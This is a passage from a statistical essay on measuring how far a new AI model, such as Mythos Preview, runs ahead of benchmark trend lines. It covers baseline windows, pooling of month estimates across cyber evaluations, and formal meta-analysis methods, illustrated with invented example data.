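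For time horizons, the error in the new model's own estimate can be even larger. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. If horizons double every 4 months, using the lower end of that interval instead of 16 hours would reduce the model's lead by 3.7 months, and using the upper end would increase it by 7.1 months, even if the trend line were known perfectly. METR considers measurements in this range too unstable for precise comparisons.

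AISI's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs to get an interval for each model's horizon. This interval captures the uncertainty in measuring that model, which a trend bootstrap misses, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the trend line that comes from the choice of models. To include both, a fuller calculation would, in every draw, resample the tasks for each model, including the new one, then resample the earlier models, refit the line and convert the new score into months.

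Random errors in the release dates flatten the slope on average, an effect called regression dilution, whereas random errors in the scores make the slope uncertain without biasing it. In the example, date errors with a standard deviation of one month would flatten the slope by about 8%, enough to raise the estimated lead from 2.4 months to about 3.3. *How good is Mythos?* acknowledges that release dates only roughly track when progress happened and treats the mismatch as noise, but that noise tends to lengthen the estimated lead of a model above the trend.

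### The baseline window

No bootstrap covers the choice of baseline window, because every draw uses whichever window the analyst picked. Here is an invented benchmark that rises quickly and then levels off:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 50% | 61% | 71% | 74% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

A new model scores 88% in month 21. Its lead depends on which of the earlier scores the analyst uses:

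| Baseline window | Slope (logits a month) | Predicted score | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | 0.149 | 96% | −7.6 |
| Months 0–18 | 0.062 | 83% | 6.5 |
| Months 9–18 | 0.018 | 78% | 40.5 |

The plateau on SWE-bench Verified created a less extreme problem of the same kind. A long window averages over periods in which progress may have had different causes, while a short one contains few models, which makes the slope uncertain. Analysts can fix the window before the new model's results appear, to avoid choosing one that suits their conclusion, and can report the lead for more than one window to show how much the choice matters.

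AISI's cyber time horizons show how much the window can matter. AISI measures these horizons at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months and described the change as an acceleration, but the two figures cover different periods. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 8-month figure covers models from early 2023 to mid-2025, when the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes to over an hour. AISI called this figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. AISI may also have measured task lengths differently. The report used experts' estimates of how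 long tasks take, while AISI later said it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks.

Some of the change comes from dropping the slower early years, so the revision does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, shows the effect of the window more directly. It found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A model with twice the predicted horizon would be 9.8 months ahead using the first figure and 5.7 months ahead using the second.

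The doubling time also affects the predicted horizon, which makes the difference larger. Suppose AISI's two trend lines both pass through 16 minutes in the same month, and a model released six months later has a horizon of 64 minutes, which is two doublings higher. With a doubling time of 8 months, the trend takes 16 months to reach 64 minutes, so the model is 10 months ahead. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it takes 9.4 months, so the model is only 3.4 months ahead.

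Individual models affect the estimate less than the window does here. When AISI left out one model at a time, it got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the lead in the same example between 2.2 and 4.0 months. In June 2025, Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months using five other sets of cyber tasks. This somewhat supports the faster figure, though his horizons came from single attempts.

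Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trend lines, so the finding that they were ahead does not depend on which line is right. The size of their lead is much less certain. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests cannot show where either model would start to fail, and both have very wide upper error bars.

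The token cap also affects the slope. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months. A new model's lead in months would not necessarily shrink, because the larger budget raises its horizon too. If the larger budget multiplies the number of doublings between any two models by 1.6, the extra doublings offset the shorter doubling time and the lead stays the same. The lead grows only if the new model gains more from the larger budget than the trend does.

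Mixing budgets, however, can create a false lead. AISI estimates that the frontier horizon was roughly 2 hours at the small budget and 14 hours at the large one. An analyst who compared the 14-hour figure with the small-budget trend, which doubles every 4.7 months, would add 2.8 doublings, or 13 months, to the model's lead even though the model is the same.

### Which models to include

The baseline should exclude the new model, because including it pulls the trend line towards its score. In the first example, adding the 77% score to the four earlier ones raises the prediction for month 12 from 70% to 74% and cuts the lead from 2.4 months to 0.8. *How good is Mythos?* excluded Mythos Preview and two models that followed it, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. When the baseline has more models, adding one more changes the trend less. When AISI fitted a trend to METR's software horizons since late 2024,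 the doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 with it.

Both AISI and *How good is Mythos?* fit their lines to frontier models only. This is appropriate for estimating when the best available model would have reached a given score, but it leaves few points to fit. It also biases the line slightly upward, because a record is the highest of several noisy scores and so tends to include some good luck. This makes the next model look less far ahead. A year in which no model sets a record adds no points, so the line may not reflect a stall in progress.

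Fitting the trend to all models gives more data but changes what the comparison means. AISI reports in a summary on its blog that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well in its tests on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If half the models in a baseline are six months behind the frontier and the rest are on it, a line through all of them runs about three months behind the frontier, so an ordinary frontier model would count as about three months ahead.

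The same thing can happen when the baseline contains only one company's models. Suppose a company has always been five months behind the industry's best and then catches up. Its new model is five months ahead of the company's own trend but exactly on the industry's. Anthropic caught up in this way on USAMO 2026, the school mathematics competition. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, far above earlier Anthropic models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached 95% in March.

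*How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview is 5 to 7 months ahead of a trend line fitted to Anthropic's own models on the AECI. It then converts the model's AECI score to the ECI scale, using models scored on both, and compares the result with the industry-wide trend. The lead falls to 1.6 months, with a range from 1 month behind to 4 months ahead. Because the conversion starts from the same AECI score, most of the drop probably comes from the change of comparison group rather than from the benchmarks in the two indices. Anthropic's own trend is still the better baseline for judging whether the company's research has sped up, but a security team that wants to know how soon other developers will match the model needs the industry trend.

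## Pooling the month estimates from separate evaluations

An analyst can pool the month estimates from separate evaluations into a single figure, as *How good is Mythos?* did for Mythos Preview's cyber skills. The pooled figure depends on the rule for combining the estimates, and its margin of error depends on how much the evaluations share the same errors.

### The cyber pooling

The post considered AISI's hacking exercises, AISI's range "The Last Ones", the benchmark CyberGym, and Microsoft's CTI-REALM-50, which tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks. It pooled the evaluations that had enough earlier scores for a trend line, in four steps:

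1. Fit a straight line to the logits of the best scores before Mythos Preview, separately for each evaluation.
2. In each bootstrap draw, refit the lines and convert the new model's score on each evaluation into months ahead.
3. Take the median of those months across the evaluations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The middle one of all the medians is the pooled estimate, and their spread indicates its uncertainty.

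The median draw for Mythos Preview was 0.75 months, and the 90th percentile was 2.6 months. For GPT-5.5, the median was 1.36 months and the 90th percentile was 4.8 months. The post's author calls the exercise a sanity check and warns that the figures are very rough because they rest on statistical assumptions that may not hold.

An invented data set shows what the procedure does. Five evaluations of one model give these leads:

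| Evaluation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months ahead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Standard error | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Resampling moves each lead up or down by an amount that depends on its standard error. Three draws might look like this:

| Draw | A | B | C | D | E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
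| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The middle of the three medians is 1.4 months. With thousands of draws and independent, normally distributed errors, it would still be about 1.4 months, with a 90th percentile of 3.0 months.

The median of the five original leads is only 1.0. The pooled estimate is higher because D and E are usually the two largest values in a draw. The median is then the largest of A, B and C, and the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. With other data, the bias can go the other way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) found the same problem in comparisons of algorithms that learn to play Atari games. For one algorithm, the expected median score after 5 training runs differed from the expected median after 100 runs by more than a third of the algorithm's average advantage over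 a rival.

Using the median within each draw still makes sense because, when an evaluation has only a few earlier scores, some draws produce an almost flat trend line and therefore an absurd lead. If this gave E a lead of 60 months in the first draw, the mean of the five leads would jump to 12.8 months, while the median would stay at 2.1.

The figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are not directly comparable, because the post pooled GPT-5.5's leads over only the evaluations that model had scores for. If a second model had exactly the same leads as the one in the table but had not been tested on A, its median would be 2.0 months instead of 1.0. The post found the two real models roughly level on the cyber evaluations they shared, and GPT-5.5 came out later, so its lead on those evaluations should be slightly smaller if anything. Its larger pooled lead therefore probably comes from pooling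 a different set of evaluations.

### What each summary rule measures

Applied to the same five leads, the common rules give quite different answers:

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count of leads above zero | 5 of 5 | Is the model ahead at all? |
| Mean | 2.3 months | How large is the lead on average over these evaluations? |
| Median | 1.0 months | How large is the lead on the middle evaluation? |
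| Trimmed mean | 1.5 months | How large is the average lead without the extremes? |
| Mean weighted by precision | 0.7 months | If all five measure one shared lead, what is the best estimate of it? |
| Mean weighted by judged quality | 1.7 or 3.1 months | How large is the lead on the evaluations the analyst trusts most? |

Counting the evaluations that put the model ahead of trend needs the least information. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter in Cochrane's handbook on reviewing medical research, accepts a count of positive and negative results as a way to test whether there is any effect. If the model were on trend and each evaluation were equally likely to err in either direction, all five would put it ahead only 1 time in 32. But five one-day leads would give the same count as five long ones, so the count cannot show whether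 the lead is large enough to matter.

Counting only the statistically significant leads is worse. Only D and E of the five are at least two standard errors above zero, so an analyst could report that most evaluations found no lead, even though C's 95% interval includes leads of almost five months. McKenzie and Brennan call this method unacceptable because it treats a test too weak to detect an effect as if it had found none. They also warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are often based on counts of this kind that nobody planned or described. R&D World also used a count when it reported that Mythos Preview won on 17 of 18 benchmarks, but it compared the model with competitors, not with a trend.

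The mean uses the size of every lead, so it is sensitive to extremes. Evaluation E alone contributes 1.4 of the 2.3 months, and without it the mean is 1.2. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme example from a set of 55 Atari games, where two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. The mean is the right choice when each evaluation represents an equal share of the skill in question and a lead of seven months counts seven times as much as a lead of one.

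The median does not reflect the sizes of the other leads. It would still be 1.0 whether D and E showed leads of 30 and 70 months or exactly one month each. McKenzie and Brennan use the median to describe how the results are distributed and report it with the range, which here is 0.2 to 7.0 months. "A median lead of one month, with leads from 0.2 to 7.0" is much more informative than the median alone.

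A median is also less sensitive to extreme values than to changes in the list of evaluations. Leaving out one of the five at a time gives medians between 0.75 and 2.0 months, and means between 1.2 and 2.9. *How good is Mythos?* ran the same check on its estimate of the model's general capability. Removing SWE-bench Pro changed that estimate most, lowering it by 0.9 points on Epoch AI's index, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

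A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which for the five evaluations are B, C and D. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter, because it resists outliers and varies less by chance than the median. On one set of 26 games, a reliable median needed 50 to 100 training runs, far more than most researchers can carry out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends the interquartile mean. With only five evaluations, though, the trimmed mean averages just three numbers, so it improves little on the median.

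Researchers have spent decades comparing rules for combining economic and business forecasts, and according to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022), they still do not agree on whether the mean or the median works better. They can check a combined forecast against what happened, but nobody observes a model's true lead, so analysts pooling month estimates cannot learn from past errors which rule to use.

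### Weights

Weighting by precision gives each lead a weight of one over its squared standard error. The weights for A to E are 4, 0.44, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.16, so A has three quarters of the total weight and the pooled lead falls to 0.7 months. This is the best estimate if all five evaluations measure the same underlying lead and their errors are independent. However, the leads range from 0.2 to 7.0 months, which suggests that the true leads may differ between evaluations. If they do, A has far too much influence, and a random-effects model would spread the weight more evenly.

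When the estimates are in months, precision weighting also biases the pooled figure for a model above the trend towards the smaller leads, even if every standard error is correct. Dividing by a shallow slope enlarges both the lead and its standard error, so the largest leads tend to have the largest standard errors and get the smallest weights.

A small standard error also doesn't mean that an evaluation is sound. CyberGym's data fit a lead of several months poorly, so its estimate would have a small standard error and get a large weight. But if Epoch AI is right that the benchmark is saturated, a large lead could hardly show up in its scores.

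When each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models, the standard errors are uncertain, and so are any weights based on them. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which elaborate weights should beat a simple average in theory but often do worse in practice. The usual explanation is that the weights are estimated with error. Equal weights are optimal when all the forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has the same correlation.

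Equal weights also have a drawback. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) describes two hypothetical models that take three tests, of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The second model is truly better only on the shortest test, by 2.5 percentage points. The equally weighted average fails to detect this difference because the shortest test is so noisy. Precision weights would reduce the noise, but they would give less than 1% of the total weight to the only test on which the models differ, however important the skill it measures.

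Analysts can also use their judgement to weight evaluations directly by importance. The pooled lead is 1.7 months if an analyst gives D and E half weight because they suspect contamination, and 3.1 months if they give them double weight because they think only D and E are hard enough for the new model. Both choices are defensible, so the analyst should state a reason for the weights, preferably one given before the results came in. For instance, an analyst who cares about attacks has a case for dropping CTI-REALM from a cyber pool because it tests defence. But Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend there, so apart from random variation, dropping it could only raise the median lead or leave it unchanged.

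*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. For each prediction about 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project calculated the pace of real-world progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded its prediction, while scores on SWE-bench Verified fell far short.

The mean pace was 75% and the median 84% across the 15 individual predictions, but pooling by category gave only 58% to 66%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so pooling the individual predictions gave that topic nearly half the weight. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures, arguing that computing power is less central to the pace of AI progress than the other categories. No statistical test could settle that judgement about importance, but the group published both sets of figures,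 so readers who disagree can use the higher ones.

### When a median hides a jump

The median estimate can stay near zero while a model makes a large advance in part of a domain, as long as fewer than half the evaluations test that part. In cybersecurity, for example, Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, and an attacker needs to do both. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting them. When models can already find flaws, an improvement in exploiting them can make a whole attack feasible, even if the model is on trend in everything else.

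The largest jumps in Epoch AI's data came from four sources: ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, the SCONE-Bench test of blockchain contracts, and ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in a JavaScript engine. Four jumps would barely affect the median of about fifteen benchmarks, however large they were.

Saturated evaluations make this worse because they hide most of a new model's lead. Adding two such evaluations, each with a lead of zero, to the five invented evaluations would halve the median lead to 0.5 months and lower the mean from 2.3 months to 1.7, even though the model would be no weaker.

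But the same property protects the median from false leads, such as the ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified, which memorised answers and a flat trend line probably inflated. An analyst cannot tell from the pooled number whether large leads on two evaluations reflect a real advance or faults in those evaluations, and has to look at which evaluations show them. If D and E both test exploit writing and A, B and C test other skills, the mean lead is 5.0 months for exploit writing and 0.6 months for the other skills, and those two figures describe the model better than any single one. Ideally the analyst sorts the evaluations by skill before seeing the leads, since the two largest of any five numbers will look like a separate group.

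Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of results above each threshold. In the invented data, all five leads exceed zero, two exceed two months and one exceeds six. The curve shows the large leads without letting them dominate.

Fisher's method instead tests whether the model is ahead on at least one evaluation. For each evaluation, the analyst calculates the probability p of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the model were on trend, then computes −2 times the sum of ln p. For the invented leads, the total is 26.0, and a total at least that large would occur only about four times in a thousand if the model were on trend on every evaluation. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the model is ahead on at least one evaluation, even though the median lead is one month. McKenzie and Brennan caution that the method does not measure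 the size of an effect and that a single evaluation can make the result significant. The method also requires the evaluations to be independent, which is seldom true of evaluations of the same AI model.

### Shared errors

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they differ from one evaluation to the next. If k evaluations have leads with the same standard error σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is:

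Var(mean) = (σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The standard error of the mean is the square root of this. With a σ of 2 months, it takes these values:

| Correlation ρ | Five evaluations | Twenty evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 months | 0.45 months |
| 0.3 | 1.33 months | 1.16 months |
| 0.6 | 1.65 months | 1.57 months |
| 1 | 2.00 months | 2.00 months |

At a correlation of 0.6, five evaluations give only about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Adding fifteen more barely reduces the standard error, which cannot fall below 1.55 months however many evaluations are pooled.

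The errors are correlated, partly because all the leads in a pool depend on the same date for the new model. If that date is a month too early, every lead is a month too long. The trend lines also share many earlier models. If Opus 4.6 was unusually strong for its date, it raises the predictions on every evaluation in which it appears and shrinks Mythos Preview's lead on each of them.

The evaluations also overlap in what they test. AISI's hacking exercises come in several levels of difficulty, and a model that is especially good at such puzzles will do well at every level. This biases several of the leads in the same direction as estimates of the model's lead in cyber skills as a whole.

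McKenzie and Brennan advise letting each study, or other independent unit, contribute only one result. In a cyber pool, an analyst could do this by averaging AISI's levels of difficulty into one lead before combining it with the rest. The standard error of that average depends on how correlated the levels' estimates are, which is unknown. The analyst could calculate the interval with a correlation of 0, which treats the levels as independent, and again with a correlation of 1, which gives the average the same standard error as a single level, to see how much the correlation matters.

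A bootstrap that resamples each evaluation separately assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose Opus 4.6 was unusually strong on both CyberGym and "The Last Ones". One draw may leave it out of the CyberGym trend, which raises the new model's lead there, and count it twice in the trend for "The Last Ones", which lowers the lead there. The two changes partly cancel, so the pooled lead barely moves. If the draw left Opus 4.6 out of both trends, both leads would rise. Separate resampling rarely produces such draws, so the pooled leads cluster too tightly and the interval is too narrow. Longjohn and colleagues make the same point about benchmark scores, where separate resampling misses any correlation between tasks.

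If five leads average one month and each has a standard error of two months, the 90th percentile of their mean is 2.1 months when the errors are independent and 3.1 months when they have a correlation of 0.6. *How good is Mythos?* describes bootstrapping each benchmark's fit and then pooling the results, so it appears to have resampled each evaluation separately, which would treat the errors as independent. If correlation affected its pooled estimate as it does in this example, the 90th percentile for Mythos Preview would rise from 2.6 months to roughly 4, while the central estimate of 0.75 months would change much less.

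A better procedure resamples the earlier models once per draw and uses the same selection for every trend line. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, applies this principle to its own scores by resampling whole tasks, which keeps the steps of each task together. The procedure is harder to carry out for trend lines, because few models have taken every evaluation and some draws will leave a line with too few points. It also doesn't account for errors in the new model's date, which the analyst can include by adding the same random shift to all the leads in a draw.

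Shared errors do less harm when comparing which of two models is further ahead. If both models took the same evaluations, a faulty trend line distorts their leads similarly, so much of the distortion cancels in the difference. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that when two models' pooled scores are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 70% of what it would be if the scores were independent. Pooling Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 over only the evaluations they shared would therefore rank them more reliably than the published estimates of 0.75 and 1.36 months do.

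## What a formal meta-analysis would add

A formal meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies using a stated protocol and a statistical model of how the studies differ. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials, and many follow the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. *How good is Mythos?* pools results without most of the steps a formal meta-analysis requires, as its author acknowledges. On the five invented leads from the previous section, the formal method gives a central estimate close to the informal one. It also estimates how much the true leads differ between evaluations, which a single pooled number does not show.

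### Steps before the pooling

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) open *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the handbook's chapter on statistics, with a section headed "Do not start here!" They warn that a pooled figure can be very misleading if reviewers have not paid attention to the question, the choice of studies and the quality of the data.

Reviewers begin by writing a protocol that sets out the question, which studies qualify, how to measure the result, the pooling model and any planned comparisons between groups of studies. This is meant to stop them from making these choices after they know which ones favour a particular answer. For Mythos Preview, a protocol could have fixed the baseline window, the dating rule, the ceiling for CyberGym and the treatment of SWE-bench Verified, any of which can change the estimated lead by weeks or months. *How good is Mythos?* mentions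 no protocol, and its author could hardly have written one before the announcement that prompted the post. Analysts who expect more releases can write a protocol before the next one and apply it to each new model.

The reviewers then search systematically for every study that might qualify and record which ones they leave out and why. AI has no register of evaluations, so an analyst would have to search developers' system cards, testers' reports and public leaderboards. *How good is Mythos?* describes its pool only as each cyber benchmark "with enough trend data". Readers can't tell how many earlier scores were enough, or whether the average number of steps on "The Last Ones" qualified.

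Next, reviewers assess each study for flaws, even when the results agree. Cochrane requires this because consistent studies can all be flawed, which should weaken the conclusion. For example, if five benchmarks all leaked into the training data, they could all show a large lead that doesn't exist.

Each study then needs an effect size in a common unit, here the lead in months, with a standard error. That standard error should include the uncertainty in both the trend line and the new model's score, but testers often publish no error for the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that error bars were largely absent from question-and-answer evaluations. If the tasks are independent, analysts can calculate the score's standard error as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the success rate on n tasks.

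This formula underestimates the standard error when tasks come in related groups. Miller, who works at Anthropic, tested it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong, so its answers are not independent. The simple standard error was 0.44 points, but it rose to 1.34 after accounting for the groups. If a meta-analysis weights studies by precision, a standard error that is a third of its correct size gives a study nine times the weight it should have.

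Running a model repeatedly on the same tasks reduces only part of the error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models in language teaching, differences between tasks account for 85% to 92% of the variance when each task is run three times. "The Last Ones" is a single simulated network, so ten attempts at it measure how much a model varies from run to run but do not show how it would do on other networks.

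### Fixed-effect and random-effects models

A fixed-effect model assumes that every evaluation estimates the same true lead and that the results differ only by chance. If yᵢ is the lead on evaluation i, the pooled lead and its standard error are:

wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

pooled lead = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

SE = 1/√Σwᵢ

For the five invented leads, this gives 0.70 months, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.55.

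Cochran's Q tests whether chance alone could produce differences this large:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled lead)²

With k evaluations and one shared lead, Q should average k − 1, which is 4 here. The five leads give 9.74, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Evaluation E, with its lead of seven months, contributes 6.3 of the 9.74. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a percentage:

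I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q = 59%

About 59% of the variation between the leads therefore comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error.

A random-effects model assumes instead that the true lead differs between evaluations, usually following a normal distribution with variance τ². The simplest estimate of τ² comes from a method that the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ) = 5.74/2.19 = 2.62

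The true leads therefore have an estimated standard deviation, τ, of 1.6 months. The model adds τ² to each evaluation's squared standard error before calculating the weights, which makes them more equal:

| Evaluation | Lead (months) | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 75% | 34% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8% | 20% |
| C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5% | 15% |
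| D | 3.0 | 1.5 | 8% | 20% |
| E | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3% | 11% |

The pooled lead rises to 1.69 months, with an interval from −0.25 to 3.63. This figure estimates the average lead across evaluations like these five.

Deeks and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing between the two models, but they warn against basing the choice on a test of heterogeneity, because these tests often miss real differences when there are few studies. The choice should depend on whether the true effects could plausibly be identical, and for AI evaluations that test different skills they could not. If the leads do differ, the fixed-effect figure of 0.70 months may not describe the AI model's lead on any of those skills.

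The informal procedure, which took the median within each bootstrap draw, gave 1.4 months for the same data, with a 90th percentile of 3.0. The random-effects model gives the same 90th percentile, so the informal procedure would have been nearly as good for an analyst who wanted only a central figure and a plausible upper value.

The formal model can also give a prediction interval, the range in which the true lead on another, similar evaluation is likely to fall:

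pooled lead ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

For 95% coverage with five evaluations, t is 2.78, and the prediction interval runs from 3.6 months behind trend to 7.0 months ahead. A security team facing a skill that nobody has tested should use this interval, because the confidence interval covers only the average. With many evaluations, the confidence interval could become very narrow even if the model were far ahead on some skills and behind on others.

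### Why five evaluations measure heterogeneity poorly

Five leads are too few to estimate τ² precisely. Even if every lead were free of measurement error, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. The measurement errors in the example add to the uncertainty. The Q-profile method, which Deeks and colleagues recommend only with a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, gives a 95% interval for τ from zero to 7.8 months. The data are therefore compatible both with one shared lead and with leads that have almost nothing in common.

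The estimate also depends heavily on E. Removing E lowers τ² from 2.62 to 0.10, I² from 59% to 6%, and the pooled lead from 1.7 months to 0.6. If contamination caused E's large lead, it also caused nearly all the evidence of heterogeneity.

Among other estimators, restricted maximum likelihood (the default in Cochrane's software) gives a τ² of 2.50, and the Paule–Mandel method gives 3.66. The choice hardly affects the pooled lead, which is 1.67 months with the first and 1.79 months with the second. Deeks and colleagues report a similar pattern in medical reviews, where the choice of method can change the estimated heterogeneity substantially but seldom changes the pooled effect much.

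The ordinary confidence interval treats τ² as known and is therefore too narrow. The Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment allows for the uncertainty in τ², and Deeks and colleagues prefer it when there are more than two studies and the estimate of τ² is above zero. For the five leads, the ordinary interval runs from −0.25 to 3.63 months and the adjusted one from −1.3 to 4.7 months. But with only two or three studies, the adjusted interval can be too wide to be useful and the ordinary one is probably too narrow, so Deeks and colleagues advise comparing both.

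An analyst can also show what the pooled lead would be under several assumed values of τ:

| Assumed τ (months) | Pooled lead (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.1 to 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.4 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | −1.7 to 5.9 |

This takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Readers who think cyber skills advance together can use the upper rows, and those who expect them to advance separately can use the lower ones.

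### Missing results and certainty

Selective reporting can affect any pool of published results. BCcampus' *Results of the meta-analysis*, a teaching text, cites a study of 42 medical meta-analyses in which researchers added unpublished data held by the US drug regulator. The added data changed the estimated benefit in 93% of the meta-analyses, in either direction.

The usual check for this bias is a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its standard error. Without bias, the imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the precise ones. If researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the plot has fewer points. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry with a regression, and some analysts extend the regression line to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

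This check works badly for leads in months. The largest leads tend to have the largest standard errors, so the plot is lopsided for any model above the trend, even if testers publish everything. For the five invented leads, extending the regression line to a standard error of zero gives a corrected lead of −0.8 months, which would mean the model is behind trend, although it is ahead on all five evaluations. Five results are also too few, since statisticians usually reserve the test for ten or more studies.

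Comparing the documents directly is more useful. An analyst can list the tests that a developer reported for its previous model and check which are missing from the new system card. This doesn't reveal the missing scores, but it shows readers how many there are and which skills they measure.

Cochrane reviewers finish by grading their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, using the GRADE system. They lower the grade for flawed studies, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, likely missing results, and evidence that addresses the question only indirectly. They would downgrade a pool of cyber evaluations for most of these reasons. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, for instance, so they are indirect evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. A grade of low or very low seems right for any estimate of Mythos Preview's cyber lead from so few public scores.

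### Whether the model fits AI evaluations

The standard formulas assume that the studies are independent. Evaluations of the same AI model have correlated errors because they all use the same date for it and their trend lines share many older models. The heterogeneity statistics can't detect an error that shifts every evaluation's estimate by the same amount. For example, dating the new model a month too early raises the pooled lead from 1.7 months to 2.7 but leaves Q, I² and τ² unchanged.

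Positively correlated errors also make the estimate of τ² too small, because they spread the leads less than independent errors would. If all the leads have a standard error of σ and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the usual estimate is too low by about ρσ². With a standard error of two months and a correlation of 0.6, the shortfall is 2.4, nearly as much as the whole estimate in the example. The analyst would then understate both how much the lead really differs between skills and how uncertain the average is.

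Another objection is that the average may not be the quantity of interest. Deeks and colleagues respond to the complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by saying that this is reasonable when the question is about fruit. An average across cyber evaluations can therefore suit a government that wants one measure of cyber progress, but it may not help a software company that wants to know how fast attackers can turn a published flaw into a working exploit.

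Differences between skills can then be the main finding. Suppose again that D and E test exploit writing and A, B and C test other skills. The precision-weighted leads are 4.1 months for exploit writing and 0.3 months for the rest. A test of the difference between the groups gives a Q of 7.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. The variation within the groups gives a Q of 2.1, while chance alone would give about 3. The split by skill therefore accounts for all the excess variation, and two leads describe these data better than one average with a wide interval.

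That result is convincing only if the analyst chose the groups before seeing the leads. Deeks and colleagues treat groups chosen after seeing the results as a source of hypotheses, and they advise against regressions on study characteristics when there are fewer than ten studies. They also say that skipping the meta-analysis is a proper response to large differences between studies' results.

Evidence from single benchmarks suggests that such differences are real. *L2-Bench* covers 12 teaching skills, and the performance of all nine models tested varied across them more than chance would explain. A new model's lead over trend may not be equally uneven, however, because its predecessors may have had the same strengths and weaknesses.

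### Models for grouped and sparse results

A multilevel model can handle several related evaluations from the same tester. For evaluation i by tester j, it divides the lead into four parts:

leadᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

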